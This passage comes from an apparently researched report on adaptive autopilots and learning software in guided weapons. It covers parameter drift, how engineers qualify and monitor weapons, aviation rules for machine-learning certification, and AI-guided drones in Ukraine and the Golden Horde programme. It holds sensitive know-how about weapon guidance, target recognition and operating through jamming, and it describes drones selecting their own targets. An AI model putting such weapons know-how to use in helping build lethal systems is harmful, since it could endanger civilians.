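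All these accounts treat the MH-96 as one of several causes of the loss. It had flown safely through a very wide range of conditions, and the accident began with a faulty motor and a confusing display. A missile has no pilot who could misread a display or recover from a spin. The limit cycle is the problem that applies most directly to missiles. Engineers had seen it before and tolerated it until it coincided with other failures.

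### Remedies

After the Rohrs results, engineers added safeguards to the update rule. The heading example, in which noise raised the gain from 10 to the limit of 20 in about 100 seconds, shows roughly the benefits and drawbacks of each safeguard.

A dead zone switches off adaptation while the measured error is small. If the rule ignores errors below 0.3 degrees, three times the r.m.s. noise, ordinary noise rarely triggers adaptation. The gain's drift falls from 0.1 to about 0.003 per second, so the gain would take nearly an hour to reach its limit. But the autopilot also stops correcting real errors smaller than 0.3 degrees, and a lasting disturbance above the threshold can still cause drift.

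A bound on the parameters stops the gain from rising above a chosen value. With a maximum of 14, the margin never falls below 3.1 dB, however long the noise lasts. But the designers have to know in advance which gains are safe, and adaptive control was attractive partly because it required less advance knowledge. The bound also prevents the autopilot from reaching a gain of 17 when the missile needs it.

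Some update rules include a leak, which pulls the gain back towards its starting value. Suppose the gain starts at 10 and the leak lowers it by 0.1 a second for every unit above that. Noise alone then raises the gain only to 11, where the leak balances the upward drift from noise. The leak also works against useful learning, because the missile would need a continuing r.m.s. error of about 0.22 degrees to hold the gain at 15.

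Filtering removes frequencies at which the model is unreliable or noise dominates. If the noise is spread evenly up to 50 cycles per second and a filter passes only the part below 5, about a tenth of the squared noise remains, and the drift slows tenfold. The filter also delays the gains' response to a real change.

Xargay and colleagues write that most of the early safeguards weakened adaptation to varying degrees and could not always prevent drift in a predictable way. They prefer L1 adaptive control, but they are not neutral, since two of them, Hovakimyan and Cao, developed it. L1 control estimates errors very quickly but passes the correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the aircraft's own autopilot. The filter keeps rapid changes in the estimates away from the control surfaces, and its design determines the trade-off between performance and robustness.

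They did, however, test the Rohrs problem in flight. They added an adaptive loop to the commercial autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft and used software to insert artificial lags between the aircraft's response and the adaptive loop. They report that the L1 controller kept the aircraft stable and its response predictable, both in simulations with the real hardware and in flight tests. They also tried some of the older safeguards in this setup and found that these restored stability too.

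#### A fixed controller underneath

Perhaps the most important safeguard is a fixed baseline controller. Engineers first design an ordinary autopilot with adequate margins, often with gain scheduling, and then add the adaptive correction to its output:

fin command = baseline command + adaptive correction

The correction starts at or near zero and stays small as long as the missile behaves like the reference model. If the aerodynamics are close to what the designers expected, the weapon flies almost as it would without the adaptive part.

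Dydek and colleagues combined this structure with bounded parameters to redesign the X-15's controller. They calculated fixed gains at ten points along a planned flight and added an adaptive correction. If the adaptive gains grew past a set maximum, an extra term in the update rule pushed them back. The rule also discounted error caused only by a control surface reaching the end of its travel, because no gain could remove that error and the gains would otherwise keep growing. In simulation, the redesigned controller completed the mission despite the same 80% loss of effectiveness under which the MH-96 failed.

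They conclude from this that, with such controllers, all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. The simulation cannot support a claim that broad, because they designed the new controller specifically for a loss of effectiveness and the simulation included no confusing display. The redesign also measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did. They did not report a run with the new baseline alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adaptation. Their proof of stability relies on a result from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, which holds when the commands vary slowly enough. A missile chasing a manoeuvring target may not meet that condition.

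Flight tests of the same general structure produced mixed results. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, describes flights in September 2010 with a 54-pound, jet-powered scale model of an airliner. A pilot on the ground flew it with a robust fixed controller, and then with the same controller plus an adaptive part that had a dead zone and bounds on its parameters.

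In one test, the engineers delayed the control signals by 0.02 seconds and added another 0.005 seconds every five seconds until the aircraft became unstable. The fixed controller tolerated a delay of 0.070 seconds and the adaptive version 0.065 seconds. At a delay of 0.025 seconds, the adaptive version followed pitch commands more smoothly, though conditions differed between the two flights. Despite the safeguards, some adaptive parameters behaved during this test in a way that Gregory and colleagues call typical of parameter drift, and they recommended further analysis and tuning.

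They also used other control surfaces to make the aircraft artificially less stable. When they removed all its natural pitch stability and roll damping, roll oscillations forced the crew to break off the manoeuvre with either controller. The oscillations were larger with the adaptive version, but it had flown in more turbulence. On a calm day with no simulated fault, the adaptive version followed commands while moving the control surfaces less. An adaptive layer can therefore improve tracking while slightly reducing tolerance of delay.

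NASA chose a simpler rule for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket for crewed missions. The adaptive part strengthens a fixed controller's response when the rocket departs too far from its intended attitude and, unlike the rule in the heading example, can also weaken the response when it detects unwanted oscillation. Engineers could relate the design directly to ordinary stability margins. In 2013, they tested the software on an F/A-18 aircraft that imitated the rocket's slow pitching, over more than 100 simulated trajectories, some with extreme conditions.

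### An adaptive autopilot in production

A weapon need not always have a fixed autopilot, although parameter drift, the Rohrs results and the X-15-3 accident could suggest otherwise. The main example is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. It steers by inertial navigation and satellite positioning, and has a published range of up to 15 nautical miles (28 km). In the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition*, Boeing engineers Wise and Lavretsky describe the JDAM's adaptive autopilot, which the company developed with Air Force research funding.

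The guidance kit has to steer a warhead whose aerodynamics the designers don't know exactly, and whose mass and balance may differ from the specification. These differences could significantly reduce accuracy. Boeing designed a robust fixed controller and added an adaptive controller that responds when the bomb's behaviour departs from a reference model. The kit for the 500-pound Mk 82 bomb was the first version to receive the new algorithms.

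Boeing then used the approach for the Laser JDAM, which can also follow a laser spot that someone keeps on a fixed or moving target. This version adds a nose sensor, external wiring and straps, which alter the airflow. Designers would normally measure the effect in a wind tunnel and revise the gains, but Boeing kept the existing flight control system and added an adaptive controller that engages only if the bomb begins to deviate from its nominal behaviour. According to Wise and Lavretsky, this saved time and money by letting the company develop and test the new version without expensive wind-tunnel work.

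In tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a laser-guided Mk 82 directly hit a moving target. The IEEE Control Systems Society reported in 2011 that the Laser JDAM had entered production. Adaptive gains have therefore spread from research aircraft to a mass-produced weapon.

Wise and Lavretsky were describing their own company's product, and they don't report the number of drops, the miss distances or a comparison with the fixed controller alone, so it is hard to judge how often the adaptive part engages or how much accuracy it adds. A bomb gliding towards a ground target is also probably easier to control than an interceptor that must make hard turns in its last second. But the case shows that an armed force has accepted adaptive gains when a fixed controller provides most of the control.

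This example also shows why it matters which part of a weapon's behaviour adapts. The adaptive controller changes how the JDAM moves its fins. A person still supplies the coordinates or points the laser, and the update rule does not affect that choice. A rule against all weapons that adapt after launch could cover this bomb, although its adaptation is meant to make it land closer to the target a person chose.

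### What a missile simulation leaves unproved

Research on adaptive missile autopilots continues, mostly in simulation. Dorsey and colleagues found that their fixed autopilot performed poorly with extreme errors in the aerodynamics, and their study also shows how an adaptive layer might help. They kept the three-loop autopilot as the baseline and added a correction from an algorithm called retrospective cost adaptive control. At each time step, the algorithm uses data from the flight so far to calculate which adaptive gains would have produced smaller acceleration errors without excessive fin movement, then applies those gains at the next step.

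The paper calls this online learning, but the algorithm changes only control gains and has nothing to do with recognising targets.

To test the adaptive layer, Dorsey and colleagues cut all the fixed autopilot's gains to a fifth of their proper values. The missile then intercepted poorly, but adding the adaptive layer restored its earlier performance. The layer also kept the missile close to an ideal path despite the errors in the aerodynamics.

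These results show that the algorithm can compensate for large errors of the kinds the researchers introduced. However, the simulated missile moves only in a vertical plane, so the tests can't show unwanted interactions between pitch, yaw and roll. None of the tests varies the sensor noise or lets the body bend, though noise and unmodelled motion make adaptive gains drift. The algorithm also relies on information about the missile's tendency to accelerate the wrong way at first, which is calculated at every step from the missile's equations of motion. A real missile's computer would have to work this out from imperfect aerodynamic data.

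More simulation would help, especially if it modelled noise, realistic actuators and all three axes of motion, but it would still cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. Orr, who analysed the X-15's limit cycle with a pencil-and-paper method from the early twentieth century, told NASA that "if today's designers relied only on simulation, they may not have found this case".

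## Why is a weapon that changes itself hard to test?

Simulation can miss a fault like the X-15's limit cycle, so engineers also test real hardware and conduct a few live firings before a weapon enters service. The results of this process, called qualification, apply to one design running one version of its software. Qualification suits most guided weapons, because conventional weapons mostly "rely on a preprogrammed set of rules" (Chakour, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*). If a weapon changes itself after launch, the results may stop applying during the flight.

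### How engineers qualify a weapon

Qualification starts with requirements, each of which gives the conditions and a result that a test can check. One might be that the missile passes within 5 metres of a target turning at 6 g, in winds of up to 15 m/s, in at least 90% of firings. For a seeker that recognises vehicles, a requirement might limit how often it classifies a lorry as a tank.

Engineers simulate thousands of flights, each with random values for the wind, the missile's mass, the sensor errors, the effectiveness of the fins and the target's manoeuvres. If the missile meets the requirement in 9,400 of 10,000 runs, they estimate a success rate of 94%. They can pool the runs because every run used the same software.

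In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the real seeker and flight computer sit on a table that rotates as the missile would, while a projector or radio transmitter shows the seeker an artificial target. The fin commands go to a simulation of the missile's motion, which then moves the table and the target. These tests can reveal timing errors and sensor faults that a purely mathematical model leaves out, provided the flight computer runs the same code it will use in flight.

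Live firings mainly check the simulation. Engineers use it to predict a flight, then fire the missile and compare the actual flight with the prediction. If the predictions hold in a handful of firings, engineers trust the simulation in conditions they haven't tested. That trust is justified only if the weapon follows the same rules in those conditions as it did in the firings.

Finally, configuration control ties the evidence to an exact version of the software. Engineers record every file and assess the effects of any change before they load it. They can also compare the file's checksum, a number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, with that of the tested version. A weapon that rewrote its own parameters would fail this comparison soon after launch.

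Even with fixed software, the rounds that engineers test always differ slightly from the rounds that soldiers fire. Rocket motors vary, and test rounds often carry a radio transmitter in place of the warhead. Engineers treat these differences as random scatter around a single design and measure its size. But changes that come from learning depend on what the weapon has sensed, which an enemy can influence.

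### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each firing, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n.

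| Firings without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 20 perfect firings, the weapon might still fail as often as one time in seven, or about 14%. One failure among the 20 would raise that upper limit to about 22%. Engineers would normally correct the fault, and strictly speaking the count should then start again, because the earlier firings tested different software. In practice, they argue that the correction changed nothing else, and they can support this by comparing the two versions.

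Suppose learning could leave the weapon in ten materially different states, for example because it had adjusted to snow, desert or city streets. Testers would need 300 firings per state, or 3,000 in total, to bound each state's failure rate at 1% by firings alone. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, they would need about 530 per state, or 5,300 in total. At $1 million per missile, even the smaller programme would use $3 billion worth of missiles.

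The multiplication is not always necessary. If every test round could learn just as it would in service, and each state arose as often in testing as in war, 300 firings without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on the average failure rate, however many states there were. But the average can hide a bad state, because a weapon that failed 20% of the time in a state that arises in one mission out of 20 would add only one percentage point to the average. Nobody knows before a war how often each state will arise, and an enemy who discovered the bad one would try to bring it about.

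### Failures too rare to measure

An armed force may accept a missile that misses one target in 100, but it will want a much lower rate of attacks on, say, civilian buses. Showing that such attacks happen in fewer than one flight in a million would take about three million flights with no such attack.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the same problem for systems such as aircraft controls. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours on average. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take 114 years before one failed.

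Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it changes during a mission, they write, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, each time putting the system into a random state that fits that moment. If a loitering munition learned for two hours, testers would therefore learn little about the version 90 minutes after launch by testing the version at launch. Software that learns can also acquire a fault after its last test, whereas Butler and Finelli describe software faults as "present at the beginning of and throughout a system's lifetime", since software does not wear out.

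If learning improves a weapon, the failure rate measured at launch may be a cautious estimate for later, but the improvement may be too slow to reach the required reliability. Engineers have used a related argument for software that they repair after each failure, with reliability growth models that extrapolate from the falling failure rates of successive versions. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, finding just the last fault that kept the program from the required reliability would take about 340,000 years.

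In that program, people diagnosed and corrected each fault. A weapon that learns in flight has nobody to do this, and its performance may get worse. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that aircraft systems that learn in operation may adapt in ways that degrade their performance.

Other specialists see more room for measurement. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". These views are compatible with Butler and Finelli's, whose objection concerns extremely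 low failure rates. Engineers can measure a miss rate of a few per cent, but they usually can't measure a very low rate of attacks on the wrong object, even if the weapon's software is fixed. They therefore also have to rely on arguments about how the weapon works, which are harder to make when the way it works can change.

### Covering many states at once

The figure of 3,000 firings applies only if engineers have no other evidence, and they rarely rely on firings alone. An update rule is itself fixed software. If engineers freeze the rule and the starting values, what the weapon learns depends only on what it senses during the flight. They can then simulate whole flights, including the learning, and reach thousands of states without firing a weapon.

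*Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) presents an efficient way to test systems that include adaptive controllers in simulation. With such a controller, a slight difference in conditions can produce a drastically different trajectory, so a regular grid of simulations might miss a failure. The method gives each simulated flight a score, which is positive if the flight met the requirement. A statistical model fitted to these scores predicts the outcome under untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next simulations are then run under the conditions where it is least certain whether the system would pass. In three case studies, this improved the predictions by up to 50% over earlier methods.

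The method assumes that the same conditions always produce the same flight and that every uncertain quantity lies within a known range. Quindlen and colleagues also caution that such predictions are less accurate where simulations are sparse. The assumptions are reasonable, at least approximately, for an autopilot that adjusts its fin gains, because the main unknowns are a few physical quantities and engineers know roughly how far each can vary. For a model that learns from camera images, the conditions would include every image the camera might record and the order of those images, which no one can reduce to ranges for a few numbers. Errors in the simulated images would also do more damage than usual, because the model would learn from them as well as respond to them.

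Proofs can cover even more states than simulation. If engineers prove that a missile stays stable however its gains change within the update rule's limits, the proof covers infinitely many states.

A similar limit on a recognition model would be much less useful. Engineers could restrict how far each parameter may move, but small changes to many parameters might still make the model mistake a lorry for a tank. Restricting the output would be easier. If the model stayed frozen and learning could only raise the confidence score required for an attack, the changed munition would attack a given object only if the original would have attacked it too. But this guarantee doesn't extend to a whole flight. The changed munition might pass over one vehicle and attack a second, which the original would never have reached because it would have destroyed itself attacking the first.

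The main obstacle to testing recognition is collecting and labelling enough images, rather than computing time. A computer that checks an image in a tenth of a second could check three million in three and a half days, and a perfect result would bound the error rate at one in a million. Butler and Finelli accept that extreme reliability is measurable for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. But somebody has to collect three million independent, realistic images and determine the right answer for each. A thousand frames from one flight past one tank count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. The result still applies at the moment of attack if the model is frozen, but if the model learns, the testers have to repeat the check for every state it might reach, or show why they needn't.

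### Runtime monitors

Engineers can also let a component change freely and check its behaviour during the flight. A runtime monitor compares the weapon's state with a preset limit. If the weapon comes too close to the limit, the monitor switches from the complex controller to a simpler one that engineers have thoroughly verified.

Suppose a loitering munition flies at 40 m/s under a learned controller and must not leave its search area. The backup controller can turn it at 10 m/s². In still air, a munition heading straight for the boundary gets 160 metres closer before the turn brings it parallel. A half-second handover adds 20 metres, and navigation error may add 50. The monitor therefore has to act at least 230 metres from the boundary.

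As long as the monitor, the switch and the backup work, the munition stays inside the area, whatever the learned controller has learned and whatever made it fly towards the boundary. Engineers therefore have to verify three fixed components instead of every state of the changing one. This is the best answer to the problem of the ten states, but it only covers properties that the weapon can measure reliably. If jamming shifts the munition's estimated position by 500 metres, the monitor will keep the munition inside the wrong area.

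A monitor can check position, speed, elapsed time and the number of attacks, but it can't check in the same way whether an object is a lawful target. That may depend on whether the people in a vehicle are trying to surrender, or whether a lorry is carrying shells or patients. No sensor measures these things directly, and no simple formula gives the answer. To check them, a monitor would need a recognition system at least as good as the one it was checking, and that system would have the same testing problems.

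Designers might add a second, frozen recognition model and allow an attack only if both models agree. If each is wrong about one object in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one in a million. But smoke or an unusual camera angle may mislead both models at once, and in the worst case the joint error rate stays at one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The second model would still stop some mistakes, but testers could not calculate the joint error rate by multiplying the two models' error rates.

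The handover also requires a safe action that the weapon can take. When a loitering munition's identification of a target is uncertain, it can often break off and climb. An interceptor closing at 1,000 m/s has a fifth of a second left when it is 200 metres from its target, which is enough time to do little except leave the warhead unarmed.

### Frozen and learning models in civil aviation

Civil aviation authorities have written more openly than armed forces about how to approve software that learns. They don't certify weapons, and an armed force might accept risks that an airline could not, but the technical problem is the same. So far, these authorities have accepted models in limited roles if they finish learning before deployment, and have excluded models that keep learning afterwards.

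The FAA calls AI that stays fixed after training "learned" and AI that keeps changing in use "learning". Each new version of a learned model has to go through safety assurance before it flies. For a learning system, the FAA writes that it is "not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a subject for research and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification might suit an airliner, which can be checked between flights, but a missile flies only once and offers no such opportunity.

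The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the agency will initially accept only models that manufacturers train on labelled examples before deployment. The model in the aircraft must be static and under configuration control. Even running the same model on a different computer requires an analysis of which evidence still holds.

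Aviation regulators also place tight limits on frozen models. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA excludes machine learning from levels A and B for now. In the United States, Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network was acceptable, but the network only recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot and is at level D. One reason for the caution is that a standard measure of software testing, the share of the code that the tests run, means little for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, point out that a single test case can run 100% of the code.

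The industry is drafting a common standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. According to slides on a draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only non-adaptive models at level C or below, to reduce risk by preventing online learning. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Those two categories don't cover a model that was correct at take-off and has changed since.

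The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments. The page for its European half, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

European guidance is also widening. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends it to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user may not be present, and took comments until 12 August. Accepting reinforcement learning would not mean accepting learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still counted configuration control among the elements of AI assurance.

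### Storage, explosives and missing evidence

Engineers get less flight data from missiles than from airliners, which fly every day. Most missiles stay in their containers until someone fires them, and each firing destroys the round. Engineers can partly compensate by carrying a seeker under an aircraft and pointing it at real targets without launching a missile. These flights produce many more observations than live firings, but they can't show how the missile behaves in its last seconds.

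A missile may spend ten years or more in storage, where its sensors can drift and its seals can age. This is an argument for letting it make small corrections in flight. But maintenance crews switch stored missiles on from time to time to check them, and if each missile kept what it learned during these checks, a stock of 500 could become 500 different versions. Resetting every missile to the approved version whenever it powers up would prevent this on the ground, but missiles could still diverge after launch.

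Explosives make testing more dangerous. Before a live firing, the range staff clear the area the weapon could reach if something went wrong, and they may be able to destroy it by radio. If learning could change where the weapon flies, they have to allow for every path it might take. Designers also keep warhead arming separate from guidance, using interlocks that respond to physical signs of launch, such as sustained acceleration. Nothing the guidance software learns should be able to bypass these interlocks, and engineers can check this separation before launch because the interlocks do not change.

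Suppose a munition attacks the wrong vehicle. If its model stayed fixed during flight, investigators can load the same version into a computer on the ground, feed in the last images the munition transmitted, and see whether the mistake recurs. They can then repeat the test with a corrected version. If the model was learning during flight, investigators also need either its parameters at the moment of attack or its starting parameters and all the data it learned from, in the original order.

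EASA expects AI-based aircraft systems to record data for accident investigations, and an airliner's recorder usually survives a crash. A munition's memory probably won't survive the warhead's explosion, so the data must be sent by radio before detonation. A camera that takes 30 one-megapixel images a second, at one byte per pixel, produces 18 gigabytes in ten minutes, which would take 40 hours to send at one megabit a second. A snapshot of a model with five million parameters, at four bytes each, would take 160 seconds to send over the same link, and the model might change again before the transmission ended.

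Designers could make this easier by having the model learn only from 50 selected images, which the munition could send uncompressed in under seven minutes, or faster with compression. But the link would have to work throughout, and jamming is likely in the kind of fighting for which armed forces want weapons that can operate alone. If some images are missing, investigators may be unable to reproduce the mistake. They would then have to decide whether to withdraw the rest of the stock without knowing whether another munition could learn the same thing.

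## What do today's AI-guided weapons change while they fly?

Armed forces already use weapons that recognise targets with trained models, most visibly drones in the war in Ukraine. Most public descriptions are consistent with a model that engineers train before launch and update between missions, but they rarely specify whether the model can change during flight. Much of the information comes from manufacturers, who have an interest in making their products sound advanced.

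### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the link before the drone arrives. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, software that takes over for the last part of the flight is now fairly standard. The pilot clicks on an object, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, while the video still works. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards that object.

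One such product is the TFL-1, a small module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives its range as the final 400 to 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in at most about 18 seconds. The module has one mode for manual tracking, one for AI targeting and one with a neural network tuned for armoured vehicles. Switching modes selects a behaviour that the maker prepared in advance.

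After a drone loses its link to the pilot, its software determines what it follows. A simple tracker stores the patch of pixels the pilot marked, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers towards it. Matching gets harder as the drone approaches because the target grows in the image. If the camera has a 60-degree view and produces images 640 pixels wide, a vehicle 4 metres across covers about 4 pixels at 500 metres and about 22 at 100 metres. Some trackers therefore update the stored patch during flight. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's software can still recognise a target in shadow or among trees, where a lock on a set of pixels would fail. To do this, the software needs a model trained on what vehicles or people generally look like.

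A trained model can also correct the pilot's aim. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said that his guidance system has a "memory bank" trained on objects such as motorcycles and cars. If he places the aim point during the approach, two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts to the car. Because the software determines which object the pilot meant, it might in effect choose between two vehicles that stood close together.

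Other designs leave the pilot more to do. On Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor, which attacks other drones in the air, the pilot visually confirms a target up to 2 km away and presses a button marked "Intercept". According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the drone.

In all these cases, the weapon uses feedback to adjust its path, and a person picks the target. Neither the Kyiv Independent nor Pavlov and Hunder say whether the recognition model is frozen, but it probably is. Training a model takes much more computing power than running one, and these drones carry small, cheap computers. The terminal run also lasts only seconds, and nothing on board can check whether the model identified the last object correctly.

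The makers report large gains. Azhnyuk cited preliminary results from one brigade, in which the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20% to 80%. At those rates, a hit would take an average of 1.25 drones instead of five. Defence Matters reports the company's own estimate of a two- to fourfold improvement for about 10% more cost, and notes that nobody has published independent test data. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that the models can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

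Even so, the technology has spread quickly. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 were AI-guided, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that The Fourth Law's module had moved from retrofit kits into the Kolibri, a drone in Ukraine's official catalogue. At this level of autonomy, a person still picks every target.

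### Updates between missions

Humans still modify and train these drones' models for new conditions, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. Bondar told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian developers had moved from one huge platform towards small models, which are cheaper and easier to train and update. The government has also compiled a shared military dataset with standard labels in Delta, its battlefield management system.

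The Fourth Law advertises "over-the-air updates" for the TFL-1, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. The phrase means only that new software arrives by radio instead of cable, not that the drone improves as it flies.

Frequent software updates can still change a weapon a great deal. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that new software could significantly expand a weapon's capabilities within a week of its delivery, but that military institutions built their rules for hardware that stays the same for years. Over a few months, updates might therefore change a stock of drones whose models stay fixed in flight more than learning could change a single drone during one flight.

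### Drones that choose targets within an area

Some drones leave the choice of target to software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that a Ukrainian brigade uses. Its software can pick out a particular target from a stored database, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes how such drones work in general. He says the computer compares the camera's images with examples that people uploaded earlier, then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly towards a match. In both descriptions, the drones recognise targets using data loaded before launch, although neither rules out later changes.

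On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had selected its target with an AI system. McAuliffe adds in *Lethal algorithms* that human operators set a mission parameter, the general area, and the software picked the final strike point inside it.

Another Russian drone, the V2U, appears to go further. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer running AI software in recovered examples, and McAuliffe writes that variants from late 2025 had no hardware for external communications. Nobody could have updated those variants in flight or received images from them. It is unclear whether the V2U's AI model was frozen.

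Ukraine's practice is harder to establish. The government says a human must make any decision to strike. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select their own targets, because they spend so long flying over civilians. However, McAuliffe cites former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot. The drone was not in mass production.

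In a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones reportedly cut their own radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Small Wars Journal traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe, probably describing the same test, cites reports that someone had programmed the drones in advance, which raises doubts about whether they selected their targets themselves.

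Experts also disagree about what to call these weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that receives a goal and then works out its route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. Yet Bondar and Mande also call the V2U "fully autonomous". A drone that selects its own target would still not meet the first description if, for example, a person had planned its route.

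Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that, outside the war, a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target but relied on a map that a human had drawn. If the map marked where the drone could search or attack, it was another mission parameter that a person set.

### New targets by datalink

Some cruise missiles, including recent versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk, accept new coordinates over a satellite link after launch. Like any new target position sent by datalink, the new coordinates change only the data that the guidance system uses.

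The weapon still has to be able to reach the new target. Suppose a gliding bomb travels 8 km forward for every kilometre it descends. At a height of 10 km, it can reach a target up to 80 km away, but once it has dropped to 3 km, it can reach only 24 km. A computer can use the same formula throughout the flight, although the set of reachable targets keeps shrinking.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reports that in a US Air Force test in May 2021, a ground station sent a group of gliding bombs an "In-Flight Target Update" that directed them to a new high-priority target. The safety of such an update depends largely on the security of the communication link, because an enemy who could forge the message might redirect the bombs without altering their software.

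### Golden Horde

The bombs in that test were part of Golden Horde, a US programme for weapons that share information and divide targets among themselves. Engineers fitted an existing weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, with a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

The bombs chose from a fixed list of "plays", a term from American football. AFRL defines a play as an established behaviour that a group of weapons can switch on or off when predefined conditions hold. A mission planner also loaded rules of engagement, which limited what the bombs could do. Janes, a defence publisher, writes that the bombs could not violate these rules. AFRL therefore called the weapons semi-autonomous.

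In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under their rules the jammer was not the highest priority, so they identified two more important targets. But someone had loaded the wrong software, and the commands for the new targets never reached the bombs' navigation system. Both bombs instead hit a fail-safe location planners had set beforehand.

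The engineers corrected the software, made other improvements and checked the new version in hardware-in-the-loop simulations. According to AFRL, on 19 February 2021 four bombs found a target that had appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

The final test, on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. Besides the target update, it required two bombs to hit a single target at the same moment. A simple rule for doing this is to match the arrival time of the slowest bomb. If one could arrive in 95 seconds and the other in 110, the first takes a longer path so that both arrive in 110. The laboratory reports that the timing algorithm met the new requirement "without any software changes". This is unusually clear evidence that a weapon can handle a new task with software finished before the flight.

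The arms manufacturer BAE Systems describes its collaborative weapons technologies as "constantly learning, adapting, and self-governing". In its example, twelve bombs fly towards one destination, then change their own coordinates so that four go to the original location and four to each of two others. But BAE also says that the weapons adapt within preset levels of autonomy, and that the plays and the commanders' rules of engagement limit their collective actions. "Learning" here seems to mean receiving new information. The tests suggest that the bombs changed their paths and choice of targets by fixed rules, and did not change the limits on the mission.

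The laboratory had no plan to field Golden Horde's technology on the Small Diameter Bomb. It cancelled tests with decoys and moved on to a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

### How fixed software makes a new plan

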